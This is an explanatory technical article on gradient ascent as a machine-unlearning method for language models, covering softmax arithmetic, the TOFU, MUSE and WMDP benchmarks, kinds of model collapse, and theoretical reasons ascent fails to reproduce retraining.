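# Gradient ascent as an unlearning method, and why it can collapse a model's output distribution

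## Output probabilities, unlearning and the meanings of collapse

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something from a trained AI model, such as a person's private data, a copyrighted book or a habit of giving dangerous instructions, without retraining the model from scratch. Gradient ascent is one of the simplest ways to try this on a large language model. Ordinary training changes a model's parameters to lower its error on example texts, while gradient ascent changes them to raise its error on the unwanted texts, which makes the model less likely to produce them. The method is common and takes little compute, but running it for long often wrecks the model. Even a single step can move probability onto whatever output the model already favoured.

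### From scores to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the text is "So long and thanks for" and the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and smaller probabilities to other words. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the input and runs the model again to get the next token.

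The network's raw output is a score for each token, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities: raise e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divide each result by the total. For token i with logit z_i,

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Suppose the vocabulary held only "all", "the" and "your", with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities come to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

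Training also needs a measure of error. The usual one, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if that token was "all" and 2.41 if it was "your". The loss is zero when the model is certain of the right token, and it grows without limit as that token's probability approaches zero. Gradient ascent pushes the probability toward zero.

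Now make "the" less likely by cutting its logit from 1 to 0 and leaving the other two alone.

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 2 | 0.665 | 2 | 0.787 |
| the | 1 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.107 |
| your | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.107 |

"All" and "your" both gained probability although their logits did not change, because softmax now divides by a smaller total. Both probabilities grew by the same factor, about 1.18, so "all", which started with the highest probability, gained 0.122 of the 0.138 that "the" lost. Because the probabilities must sum to one, lowering one always raises at least one other. A real training step changes all the logits at once, and the result can be even more uneven. In the squeezing effect, most outputs lose probability and the most likely one gains it.

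Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. It is low when a few outputs have nearly all of the probability and highest when all outputs are equally likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), measures how much a distribution p differs from another distribution q, and is zero only when the two are identical. In the example, the entropy falls from 0.83 to 0.67, and the new distribution has a KL divergence of 0.06 from the old one. For comparison, three equally likely tokens would have an entropy of 1.10.

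### Two goals under one name

Interest in unlearning grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that companies delete their personal data, and machine learning researchers often take it to cover models trained on that data. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that this reading is still open to dispute. They also explain that compliance would be hard because, unlike with a database, nobody can find the specific parameters that hold a given record. A developer can instead remove the record from the training data and train a new model.

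In the standard formulation, the forget set holds the examples to unlearn, and the retain set holds the rest of the training data. The retrained model is whatever the same training procedure would produce from the retain set alone. Training involves chance, so two retrainings will differ a little, and *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) therefore defines the goal in terms of distributions. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces have the same distribution as retrained models. It is approximate if some chosen distance between the two distributions, in parameters or in behaviour, stays within a set tolerance. Retraining is exact by definition, but repeating it for a large model after every request is far too expensive, which is why people look for shortcuts such as gradient ascent.

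Much work called unlearning aims instead to stop a behaviour. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) addresses code-writing models that sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. An attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name and wait for someone to install it. The paper's training method, "Adaptive Unlearning", cut the rate of invented packages by 88% while scores on standard coding tests held up. No set of documents could be deleted to remove the fault, so there is no retrained model to compare with. Success means that the bad output stops, even under rephrased prompts, and that the model can still do everything else. Someone must also decide what counts as bad. In Yoon and colleagues' example of bomb-making, a developer has to choose whether to block only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of ordinary chemistry too.

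Removing the influence of training data and preventing a model from producing certain outputs are separate goals, and achieving one does not guarantee the other. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a developer who removes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and retrains the model. The model could still draw something very like Spiderman, because models generalise from the data that remains. Yoon and colleagues imagine the opposite case, in which a model is trained on worked mathematical solutions that its developer had no right to use. If the model later fails on those exact questions but still solves hard problems of the same type, the data may well still be influencing it.

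Unlearning can be judged by whether a model stops answering questions about the forgotten data, or by whether it behaves like a model retrained without that data. These standards can rank the same outputs in opposite orders. A retrained model will sometimes guess an answer partly right, so the model that scores lowest on these questions may not be the one closest to the retrained model. For example, a model that refuses every such question fully meets the first standard but fails the second.

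Yoon and colleagues propose reserving the term "machine unlearning" for the removal of data and using other words for the rest. The proposal is sensible, but common usage is looser, and gradient ascent uses the same update for both purposes. The meaning of a reported success therefore depends on which standard the experimenters used. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) found no method that met the stricter standard, equivalence with a retrained model, among those they reviewed in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of research up to the middle of 2026.

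### TOFU and its two scores

Most experiments on gradient ascent in language models need a setting where the retrained model is available. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built one in *TOFU*. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. Since the authors do not exist, no model can have learned facts about them in its earlier training. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 200 and then tries to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them (2, 10 or 20 authors). The retrained model is the same pretrained model fine-tuned on only the remaining authors, so it takes little compute to produce.

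The first score, model utility, measures performance on what the model should have kept. It uses three sets of questions, about the remaining fictitious authors, real authors, and general facts of the world. For each set, the benchmark measures the probability of the right answer, the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the right one (ROUGE), and how right answers compare with wrong ones. Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, so one very low value makes the whole score low. For example, eight values of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

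Forget quality, the second score, measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the retrained one on the forget set. It starts from a "truth ratio" for each question. The benchmark takes the average probability that a model gives to five false variants of the answer and divides it by the probability of a correct paraphrase, after adjusting for length. It uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. For example, one of the invented authors, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction, and a false variant might say she writes romance. A model that has learned her genre gives a low ratio, while a model that was never trained on facts about her tends to give a higher one because it has little basis for favoring the correct answer.

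The experimenter compares the ratios from the two models with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Forget quality is the test's p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. By convention, a value above 0.05 counts as meaningful forgetting. Before any unlearning, a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on all the authors scored about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10% task, so its ratios were clearly distinguishable from the retrained model's.

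A p-value above the 0.05 threshold means only that the test failed to find a difference, and the test is more likely to miss one with the 40 questions of the 1% task than with the 400 of the 10% task. Scores from different tasks therefore don't measure forgetting on a common scale. The test also uses only output probabilities. Shankar and colleagues list TOFU among the benchmarks that measure suppression well but cannot certify that knowledge is gone, since an attacker might, for example, recover it by retraining the model a little. Yoon and colleagues view TOFU more favorably because it compares against the right model, but they add that several later papers omit this comparison and check only that the answer no longer appears. Researchers still rely on TOFU. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026), for example, selects each method's settings by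 the harmonic mean of forget quality and model utility, which favors neither a ruined model nor one that has barely forgotten.

Two other benchmarks are common. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies six criteria to the unlearning of news articles and the Harry Potter books. One is that the loss on forgotten text should not be abnormally high, since that also reveals that the text was once in the training data. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. An unlearning method succeeds if it lowers accuracy on these questions while leaving general ability intact, so WMDP tests the second goal, stopping a behaviour.

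### Distribution collapse, catastrophic collapse and model collapse

Distribution collapse is the concentration of probability on very few outputs, which lowers entropy. In the three-token example, the probability of "all" would approach one. A collapsed distribution can still produce good outputs. A model that always gives the same fluent, correct answer to a question has a collapsed distribution over answers, and for some purposes that is fine. TOFU's model utility would hardly reflect the change, because its ROUGE score uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, and the probability of the right answer only rises as the model concentrates on it. A good utility score is therefore not evidence that a model's outputs are still varied.

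Catastrophic collapse is the rapid loss of a model's general usefulness during gradient ascent. The term comes from *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), in which Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran plain gradient ascent on TOFU. Model utility soon dropped to zero, and forget quality rose briefly before falling too. The KL divergence from the original model rose sharply, and the answers turned to gibberish. This kind of collapse doesn't require a narrow output distribution, since a model that drew its tokens almost at random from the whole vocabulary would have very high entropy and be just as useless.

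"Model collapse" has a different cause. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for what happens when each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output. Each model is trained in the ordinary way, with no objective that pushes probabilities down. Rare events disappear first. An event with a probability below one in a thousand will appear on average less than once in a thousand samples, and if it doesn't appear, the next model has no example to learn from. In later stages, the variance can shrink too. The group fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, in this way, and its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) rose from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original data. When they kept a tenth of it, performance declined only slightly.

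Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, ranging from any rise in error to the disappearance of rare data. They argue that the most alarming versions depend on discarding all real data at every generation, which developers do not do. One of the eight definitions, variance shrinking toward zero, is easy to confuse with distribution collapse because the results look similar, although different kinds of training produce them.

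Distribution collapse and catastrophic collapse can also occur together. Maini and colleagues print a Llama-2-7B model's answer to a question about an invented author's plans, after two epochs (passes through the forget set) of a gradient ascent variant. The answer starts as a sentence and then breaks down into "running running running". A model that puts nearly all its probability on one word, step after step, has lost both the spread of its distribution and its usefulness. The printed text is better evidence of lost usefulness than of lost spread, because greedy decoding can loop even when the most likely token has only a modest lead. Determining how narrow the distribution has become requires looking at the probabilities themselves.

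## Gradient ascent on undesired outputs: the method and its uses

Gradient ascent uses the same loss and the same software as ordinary training, with one sign changed. Write θ for the model's parameters and x for an unwanted text. The loss on the whole text is the sum of its tokens' losses:

L(x; θ) = −Σ_t log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}).

The gradient ∇L gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Ordinary training steps against the gradient, θ ← θ − η∇L, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Gradient ascent steps along it:

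θ ← θ + η∇L.

Minimising −L with ordinary training software has the same effect.

### One update, step by step

In the earlier vocabulary of "all", "the" and "your", the logits are 2, 1 and 0. If "the" is the unwanted token, its probability is 0.245, so the loss is 1.41. The gradient of this loss with respect to each logit is the token's probability, with 1 subtracted for the unwanted token, which gives 0.665, −0.755 and 0.090. If the logits were themselves the parameters, an ascent step with η = 0.5 would add half of each gradient to its logit, changing the logits to about 2.33, 0.62 and 0.05. The new probabilities would be 0.780, 0.141 and 0.079, and the loss on "the" would rise to 1.96. "Your" would lose probability even though its logit increased, which is a small example of the squeezing effect.

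In a real model, the logits depend on millions or billions of shared parameters. The program runs the unwanted text through the network, computes the loss, works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, and updates all the parameters at once. It then repeats this for the next batch. The model's outputs on other texts depend on the same parameters, so each update can unintentionally change those outputs too.

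When the forget set consists of prompts and answers, the loss can cover both or only the answers. Yao, Xu and Liu found in *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) that counting only the answer's tokens was much more effective.

### Retain losses, KL penalties and early stopping

The loss has no upper limit, so the objective does not indicate when the model has forgotten enough. Most users therefore add something to protect the model's other behaviour.

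One option is to keep training on good examples during gradient ascent. The program minimises −L_forget + λL_retain, where λ sets how much the retain set counts. This is often called gradient difference, because each step combines ascent on unwanted text with descent on text worth keeping.

Another option is a KL penalty, which compares the model with a frozen copy of the original at every token of some ordinary text. A retain loss rewards only the token that comes next, while the KL penalty also preserves how the original model spread its probability over the alternatives. Yao and colleagues put the original distribution first in the divergence, so the penalty is heavy wherever the new model gives almost no probability to a token that was likely under the original. This discourages the distribution from narrowing on the ordinary text, but the penalty does not apply to the model's answers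 to the unwanted prompts.

Early stopping leaves the objective alone and ends the run once some measure of forgetting reaches a threshold.

| Variant | What the program minimises | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent | −L_forget | Unwanted examples |
| Gradient difference | −L_forget + λL_retain | Also examples of behaviour to keep |
| KL-regularised ascent | −L_forget + λ KL(original ‖ current) | Also ordinary text and a stored copy of the original model |
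| Early stopping | Any of the above | Also a test of forgetting and a threshold |

A practical advantage of plain gradient ascent is that it needs only examples of bad answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to make a model safer, trains the model on people's judgements of its answers and often on good answers that people have written. Yao and colleagues point out that bad answers are much cheaper to collect, since users report them and testers can find them largely automatically. The bad answers don't have to come from the model's training data or from the model itself. Other versions of gradient ascent also need ordinary text, but this is usually easy to find. The method takes about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

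### Early versions

Three papers from 2019 used negative updates for different purposes. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) tried to remove training images from a classifier. Their own method adds noise to the parameters, and they compared it with ascent on those images, a baseline they called "Negative Gradient". After ascent on an entire class, the network got every image of that class wrong, as a network retrained without them would, and still made no errors on the remaining training images. After ascent on 100 images from one class, its error on those images stayed at 0%, against 15% and 19% for retrained networks on the two datasets. Even in the whole-class case, the network relearned the forgotten images very quickly when trained on them again. Golatkar and colleagues concluded that ascent had removed very little information from the parameters.

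Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, later placed ascent among the approximate alternatives to retraining and proposed judging them all by the distance between the unlearned model's parameters and a retrained model's. They also derived an update that takes little compute. It uses the gradient at the initial parameters to estimate what an example contributed to training, then adds that contribution back. This update aims to cancel a particular contribution, whereas the ascent in most language-model work continues until the output becomes unlikely.

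Language researchers, by contrast, wanted to stop models from repeating themselves. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck et al., 2019) proposed adding a penalty of −log(1 − p) at each position for every token in an unwanted set, where p is the token's probability. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) explains that this set can be every token that has already appeared in the text, except the correct next one.

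This penalty lowers the same probabilities as gradient ascent, but its push on an unwanted token's logit is proportional to the token's probability p, while the push from gradient ascent is proportional to 1 − p. When p is 0.01, the unlikelihood push is at 1% of its maximum and the ascent push is at 99%. Welleck and colleagues reduced the repetition of four-token sequences by 36% with the penalty on single tokens, and by much more when they also penalised repetition in text the model had generated. Perplexity stayed about the same. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) later argued that the single-token version can raise the probability of irrelevant tokens. The same objection applies to any method that lowers some probabilities without specifying which others should rise.

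The closest ancestor of today's method appears in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019). He and Glass worked with small dialogue models that could be made to produce replies such as "no one will help you". For each of 500 malicious sentences, a search algorithm looked for an input that made the model likely to produce it. They then took an ascent step on that pair and an ordinary training step on a normal example, repeating both until the input no longer worked. They had found in early trials that the ascent step needed the ordinary step alongside it, and this combination is essentially what is now called gradient difference.

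On a dataset of technical-support chats, the share of malicious sentences that the search could provoke fell from 16.4% to 0%. For similar sentences that were not in training, it fell from 12.6% to 2%, while perplexity rose only from 59.5 to 60.4. On film subtitles, perplexity rose more, from 70.8 to 77.9. The training also sometimes made common words in the malicious sentences, such as "you" and "are", improbable in ordinary text. He and Glass fixed this by exempting the most common words from the negative update, so that for "i hate you" only "hate" received it.

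They also used the same update to make dialogue more varied. Their original models gave one stock reply, such as "I don't know", to about 30% of inputs. They monitored the model's replies during training and took an ascent step on any that came up too often. The replies became far more diverse. The penalized replies came from the current model, whereas the malicious sentences came from a list that people had written in advance.

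### Forgetting memorised text

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, brought the method to larger language models. They used GPT-Neo, a family of openly available models, and a published set of 15,000 passages, each 200 tokens long, that attackers can extract from these models fairly easily. In the main experiment, they ran plain gradient ascent on 32 randomly drawn passages and averaged the results over five draws.

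The run ended when average extraction likelihood and average memorisation accuracy had both fallen below their averages for passages that the model had never seen. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, these thresholds were 5.7% and 33.3% respectively. Extraction likelihood is measured by giving the model the opening of a passage, at many different lengths, and counting how many ten-token runs in its continuation match the real text. Memorisation accuracy is the share of positions at which the model's top choice is the true next token.

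| Parameters | Extraction likelihood (%) | Accuracy on nine tests (%) | Dialogue score (F1) | Passes through the passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 30.9 → 1.0 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 | 17.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 67.6 → 1.9 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.8 |
| 2.7 billion | 70.4 → 1.6 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 | 10.8 |

The largest model forgot the passages with little loss in performance, and Jang and colleagues estimated that retraining would have taken 3.5 million times as much computation. The smallest model lost most of its ability to hold a dialogue. The loss also depended on the type of text. Ten passes over eight passages of corporate email lowered the middle model's average accuracy by 0.4 points, while eight passages from patents lowered it by 4.5.

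Forgetting 128 passages at once damaged models of every size. Splitting them into four groups of 32 and forgetting one group after another caused almost no loss of accuracy. Two later papers cast doubt on how far this result extends. One of them, *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (2024), reports that models degrade significantly when earlier unlearning methods run for more iterations. It proposes approximating the update that complete retraining would produce.

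Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *UNDIAL*, used the same collection of passages with the 125-million-parameter model and examined its generated text more closely. A moderate strength of ascent lowered average accuracy on six question-answering tests only from 0.503 to 0.489, but it lowered MAUVE, a score for how closely generated text resembles human writing, from 0.718 to 0.119. Accuracy tests like those Jang and colleagues used to judge the splitting strategy can therefore miss severe damage to a model's writing.

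At the strongest setting, MAUVE was 0.004 and the repetition score was 0.990, so the model produced almost nothing but repeated text. Because repetition is easy to predict, that text had a perplexity of only 3.4, compared with 17.2 for the original model's text, even though low perplexity normally indicates fluent writing. Dong and colleagues' own method lowers the logit of each unwanted token by a fixed amount and trains the model to match the resulting distribution, which gives training a definite end point. It cut three-token extraction from 0.202 to 0.111 and kept MAUVE at 0.674. Their comparison uses only the smallest GPT-Neo model, the size at which Jang and colleagues had seen the worst damage, so the gap might be smaller in larger models.

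### Stopping harmful and copyrighted outputs

Yao and colleagues applied ascent to behaviour as well as to memorised data. They mainly tested it on harmful questions and answers, using three models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. The simpler version combined ascent on the harmful answers with a KL penalty on ordinary questions. A fuller version also trained the model to give irrelevant answers to the harmful questions. Jang and colleagues had stopped at a threshold, but Yao and colleagues deliberately continued for three to five times as many batches after the loss on the harmful answers had become abnormally high.

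With the simpler version, the smallest model's rate of harmful answers fell from 47% to 1% on the questions used in training, and from 53% to 3% on new ones. The quality of its answers to ordinary questions, as scored by a separate model, dropped only slightly. But the models mostly answered harmful questions with blank space or nonsense. The share of distinct tokens in the smallest model's answers fell from 0.79 to 0.12, while on Llama 2 it rose from 0.36 to 0.95, so the models did not always become more repetitive.

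The copyright test gave a more uniform result. Yao and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, then ran gradient ascent on part of it and prompted the models with 200-character extracts. Llama 2's leak rate fell from 81% to 0%. All three models mostly completed the extracts by repeating a single character, with about seven distinct tokens per thousand. Their completions of passages from other books scored about as well as before. The KL penalty had confined most of the visible damage to the targeted prompts.

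Yao and colleagues compare this method with RLHF on the smallest model and report a lower rate of harmful answers (1% against 4%) using about 2% of the computing time. But RLHF left the model writing varied, readable answers, with a distinct-token share of 0.87, so which method is better depends on what a user should receive. Yao and colleagues argue that nonsense is the best one can expect from training without examples of good answers. That may be enough for someone who only needs the harmful answers to stop.

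The same paper improves the method by training the model, alongside the ascent, to give a fixed refusal to harmful questions. This kept the harmful rate at 1% and produced readable text. Many later papers use the original method as a baseline. On the MUSE benchmark, Dong and colleagues found that plain ascent and NPO, a gentler related method, both eventually collapsed, though NPO took longer.

### Toxicity and a perplexity above ten billion

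*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) reports a much-cited failure of gradient ascent. The researchers used gradient ascent on toxic comments as a baseline for getting GPT-2 to write fewer of them. Afterward, none of 1,000 generated texts counted as toxic, compared with 4.8% before, but perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 16.4 to more than 10¹⁰.

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a model that knew no English and guessed uniformly at random would have a perplexity of about 50,000. The damaged model's perplexity was far higher, which means it typically gave the correct next token much less probability than a uniform guess would. The toxicity result means little for such a model. The classifier's average toxicity score for its outputs even rose, from 0.06 to 0.45, although no single text crossed the threshold for being counted as toxic.

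Ilharco and colleagues' method fine-tunes a copy of the model on toxic comments, records how the parameters change, and subtracts a multiple of that change from the original model's parameters. It cut toxic outputs to 0.8% with a perplexity of 16.9. However, the comparison puts gradient ascent at a disadvantage, because the gradient ascent baseline had no retain loss or KL penalty, while Ilharco and colleagues chose the largest multiple for their own method that kept perplexity within half a point of the original.

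A further experiment with image classifiers suggests that the baseline's main fault was moving the parameters too far in a useful direction. Ascent reduced one classifier's accuracy on the tasks to forget from 64.8% to 3.9%, but its accuracy on ImageNet, a general test, also fell from 75.5% to 16.3%. When Ilharco and colleagues blended the parameters of the original and damaged models, they recovered much of the general accuracy. The blends even balanced forgetting and retention better than the subtraction method did.

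Subtraction has not fully solved the problem either. In Dong and colleagues' tests on memorised text, a strong version of it reduced MAUVE to 0.017 and left heavy repetition. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) instead searched the smallest GPT-2 for internal connections to cut, and found that removing 12 out of 11,611 reduced toxic output while the text stayed coherent.

### Recent use

Gradient ascent is still a common starting point for people with limited computing power. Lai and Chen (2025), in *NEKO at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, used it in a public competition to remove invented stories, fictitious personal details and real training documents from a language model. They used the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo, an open model, and combined ascent with a KL penalty weighted five times as heavily as the ascent term. Training stopped early, within 500 steps.

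Their entry came 15th of 24. It scored 0.824 out of 1 for resistance to attacks that use the loss to work out whether a text was in the training data. It scored 0.0 on the combined measure of forgetting the right material and keeping the rest, which is a harmonic mean of twelve scores, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 0.229, below both the organisers' minimum of 0.371 and the 0.25 expected from guessing randomly among four options.

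Lai and Chen treat the resistance score as evidence of successful unlearning, but a badly damaged model could get the same score, because its losses on training text may no longer differ from its losses on other text. They do not report the model's MMLU score before unlearning, so it's unclear how much general knowledge the training removed. They attribute part of the poor result to the small model and to the memory needed to run the original alongside it, which forced them to use smaller batches and drop a further loss term. Even so, combining a heavily weighted KL penalty with early stopping did not produce a usable balance.

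*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) still builds on ascent, applying it to image classifiers and generators. Each update shrinks the parameters slightly and mixes in random noise, takes an ordinary training step on the retain set, and takes a smaller ascent step on the forget set. The shrinking and noise are meant to keep the model from quickly relearning forgotten data, a weakness that Golatkar and colleagues found in 2019. Tran and Woo report that the combination beats existing methods on standard measures and on their own measure of relearning speed.

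In their 2026 system for suppressing software package names invented by language models, Spracklen and colleagues rejected plain gradient ascent because of catastrophic collapse. They used NPO instead and applied it only to the tokens of the invented names. They trained the model normally on valid package names and, at a lower weight, on the surrounding code. He and Glass had earlier used a cruder way of penalising only selected tokens, which penalised "hate" but not "you".

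## Does gradient ascent reverse training?

The case for gradient ascent as a way of removing data rests on a simple argument:

1. Training lowered the loss on the forget set by moving the parameters against its gradient.
2. Gradient ascent moves the parameters in the opposite direction.
3. Gradient ascent therefore leads back to a model that never saw the forget set.

The first statement is true, although training on similar retained examples also lowers the same loss. The second is true only when both steps are taken at the same parameters, and ascent starts from the final parameters, whereas the training steps were taken at earlier ones. Even if both statements were fully true, the conclusion would also require that the retrained model lies in the opposite direction and that ascent stops when it reaches that model.

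### A model with one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and two training examples, with losses ½θ² and ½(θ − 2)². Training on both examples gives θ = 1, where the two gradients, 1 and −1, cancel. If the second example is the one to forget, the retrained model is trained on the first example alone and has θ = 0.

Continuous ascent on the second example follows dθ/dt = θ − 2. Starting from θ = 1, the solution is θ(t) = 2 − eᵗ.

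| Time | θ | Loss on forgotten example | Loss on retained example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | −2 | 8 | 2 |
| ln 8 ≈ 2.08 | −6 | 32 | 18 |

Ascent at first moves θ in the right direction. The two gradients cancel at the end of joint training, so raising the loss on one example is initially the same as lowering it on the other. At time ln 2, θ reaches zero, the value it has in the retrained model. But the gradient there is twice as large as at the start, so θ passes zero at increasing speed and diverges to minus infinity.

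The right stopping point exists, but it cannot be determined from the forget set alone. Suppose there were instead two retained examples, each with loss ½(θ − 0.5)². Joint training would still end at θ = 1 and ascent would follow the same path, but the retrained model would be at θ = 0.5, which ascent passes at time 0.41. Someone with only the trained model and the forgotten example could not tell the two cases apart.

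Adding a retain loss does not fully solve this. In the original example, if the retain loss has the same weight as the ascent term, θ falls at a constant rate forever. With five times the weight, θ settles at −0.5, which is still past the retrained value.

Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call this the "missing targets" problem. The loss on each forgotten example should rise only to the value that a retrained model would give it, but that value is unknown and differs between examples. They tracked an image classifier during unlearning with SCRUB, which combines ascent with training on the retain set. The losses on individual images reached their targets at different times, and many then overshot them.

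They also tried ordinary fine-tuning with the retrained models' outputs as targets. This came close to those outputs, including on images not used in the fine-tuning, with less than 5% of the computation of retraining. A suitable model therefore existed near the original one, and the main obstacle to finding it was not knowing what its outputs should be.

### The path that training took

Gradient ascent on a single parameter moves it away from 2 and eventually through 0, the retrained model's value. With many parameters, ascent can miss the retrained model, and the order of the training steps also matters.

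The order matters even with one parameter if training takes separate steps. Suppose training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5 and takes one step on an example with loss ½(θ − 2)², then one on an example with loss ½θ². The first step moves θ to 1, and the second moves it back to 0.5. Without the first example, θ would have stayed at 0. One ascent step on the first example from 0.5 gives −0.25. Reversing the recorded change of +1 gives −0.5, which is worse, because the later step had already undone half of that change. Logging updates and later reversing them is known as amnesiac unlearning.

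The low-compute update that Thudi and colleagues derived is only approximate. It adds back an example's own gradient, but the example also shifted the parameters used to compute every later gradient. These later effects depend on the order of the data, and when each training step uses a single example, computing them takes at least as much work as training itself.

Training history matters more when training has several stages. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) analysed two linear regression models that learn the same two datasets in opposite orders. They proved that the gap between the models' predictions grows exponentially when both undergo the same gradient ascent. In the one-parameter example, a second model starting at 1.1 would be at 0.2 when the first reached 0, so the gap would have doubled. After enough steps, at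 most one model can match a given retrained model. Comparing each model with one retrained in the same order would help only for short runs, because the gap between the two retrained models is fixed.

In the same paper, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on general instructions, the TOFU authors, mathematics problems and refusals of unsafe requests, varying only when the refusals came. They then used ascent to unlearn the refusals. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one pass of ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 14.9 if the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 if it had learned them last. The models diverged within a few steps, so stopping early did not remove the dependence on training order. The theorem and the experiments cover only methods that use no retained data.

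Retraining can also teach a model a pattern that the original model never learned. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) constructs a dataset in which a simple shortcut predicts every label. A subtler pattern predicts the correct labels in the retain set and the wrong ones in the forget set. The examples are scaled so that the pattern cancels out over the full dataset, however small the forget set is. A small network trained on the full dataset uses the shortcut and never learns the pattern, while a network retrained without the forget set relies mostly on the pattern.

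Ascent does eventually bring the network to the retrained network's balance between the two, because raising the loss on the forget set favours the pattern. But the network gets there by learning something new, and under some settings this takes nearly as long as retraining. Separately, Dolgova and colleagues removed 20% of an image dataset and then reused each network's internal features to recognise flowers. Accuracy was 90.3% for the retrained networks, 89.7% for the originals and 84.4% for a method combining ascent with training on the retain set, so by this measure the original networks were closer to the retrained ones than the unlearned networks were.

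### When forgotten and retained data overlap

A model retrained without a passage usually still gives it an ordinary probability, because the model has learned from similar text. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, for example, the 1.3-billion-parameter model correctly predicted about a third of the tokens in passages it had never seen. Driving a passage's probability toward zero therefore makes a model less like the retrained one.

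Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, make this precise for a forget set F chosen at random. To the retrained model, those examples are simply new data, so its accuracy on them should be close to its accuracy on a test set:

P(|Acc_test − Acc_forget| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2|F|ε²).

With 1,000 forgotten examples, the chance of a gap of at least five percentage points is at most 1.3%. A method that makes the model fail on such a set has not reproduced the result of retraining.

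Their main theorem concerns logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each input feature a weight. It covers gradient difference, which combines ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set, averaging each loss over its own set. The data are idealised so that each example belongs to one group, the groups use separate features, and all the examples in a group push that group's weight w upward. The best weight then satisfies w·eʷ = s/λ, where λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. For ordinary training, s is the group's share of the training data, while for gradient difference it is the group's share of the retain set minus its share of the forget set.

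Take 1,000 examples, of which 100 are to be forgotten, and a group with 90 retained and 5 forgotten examples. Let λ be 0.01.

| Model | s | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95/1,000 = 0.095 | 1.71 |
| Retrained | 90/900 = 0.100 | 1.75 |
| Descent and ascent | 90/900 − 5/100 = 0.050 | 1.33 |

Retraining raises the weight slightly, because this group loses a smaller share of its examples than the dataset as a whole. The combined method lowers the weight. Every step toward that method's solution moves it further from its retrained value, so even stopping early is worse for this weight than leaving it unchanged.

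The theorem holds only for a range of group sizes, which in this example is 1 to 10 forgotten examples. At 10, retraining leaves the weight unchanged. At 11, retraining would lower the weight a little, so the combined method would start in the right direction but then lower the weight without limit.

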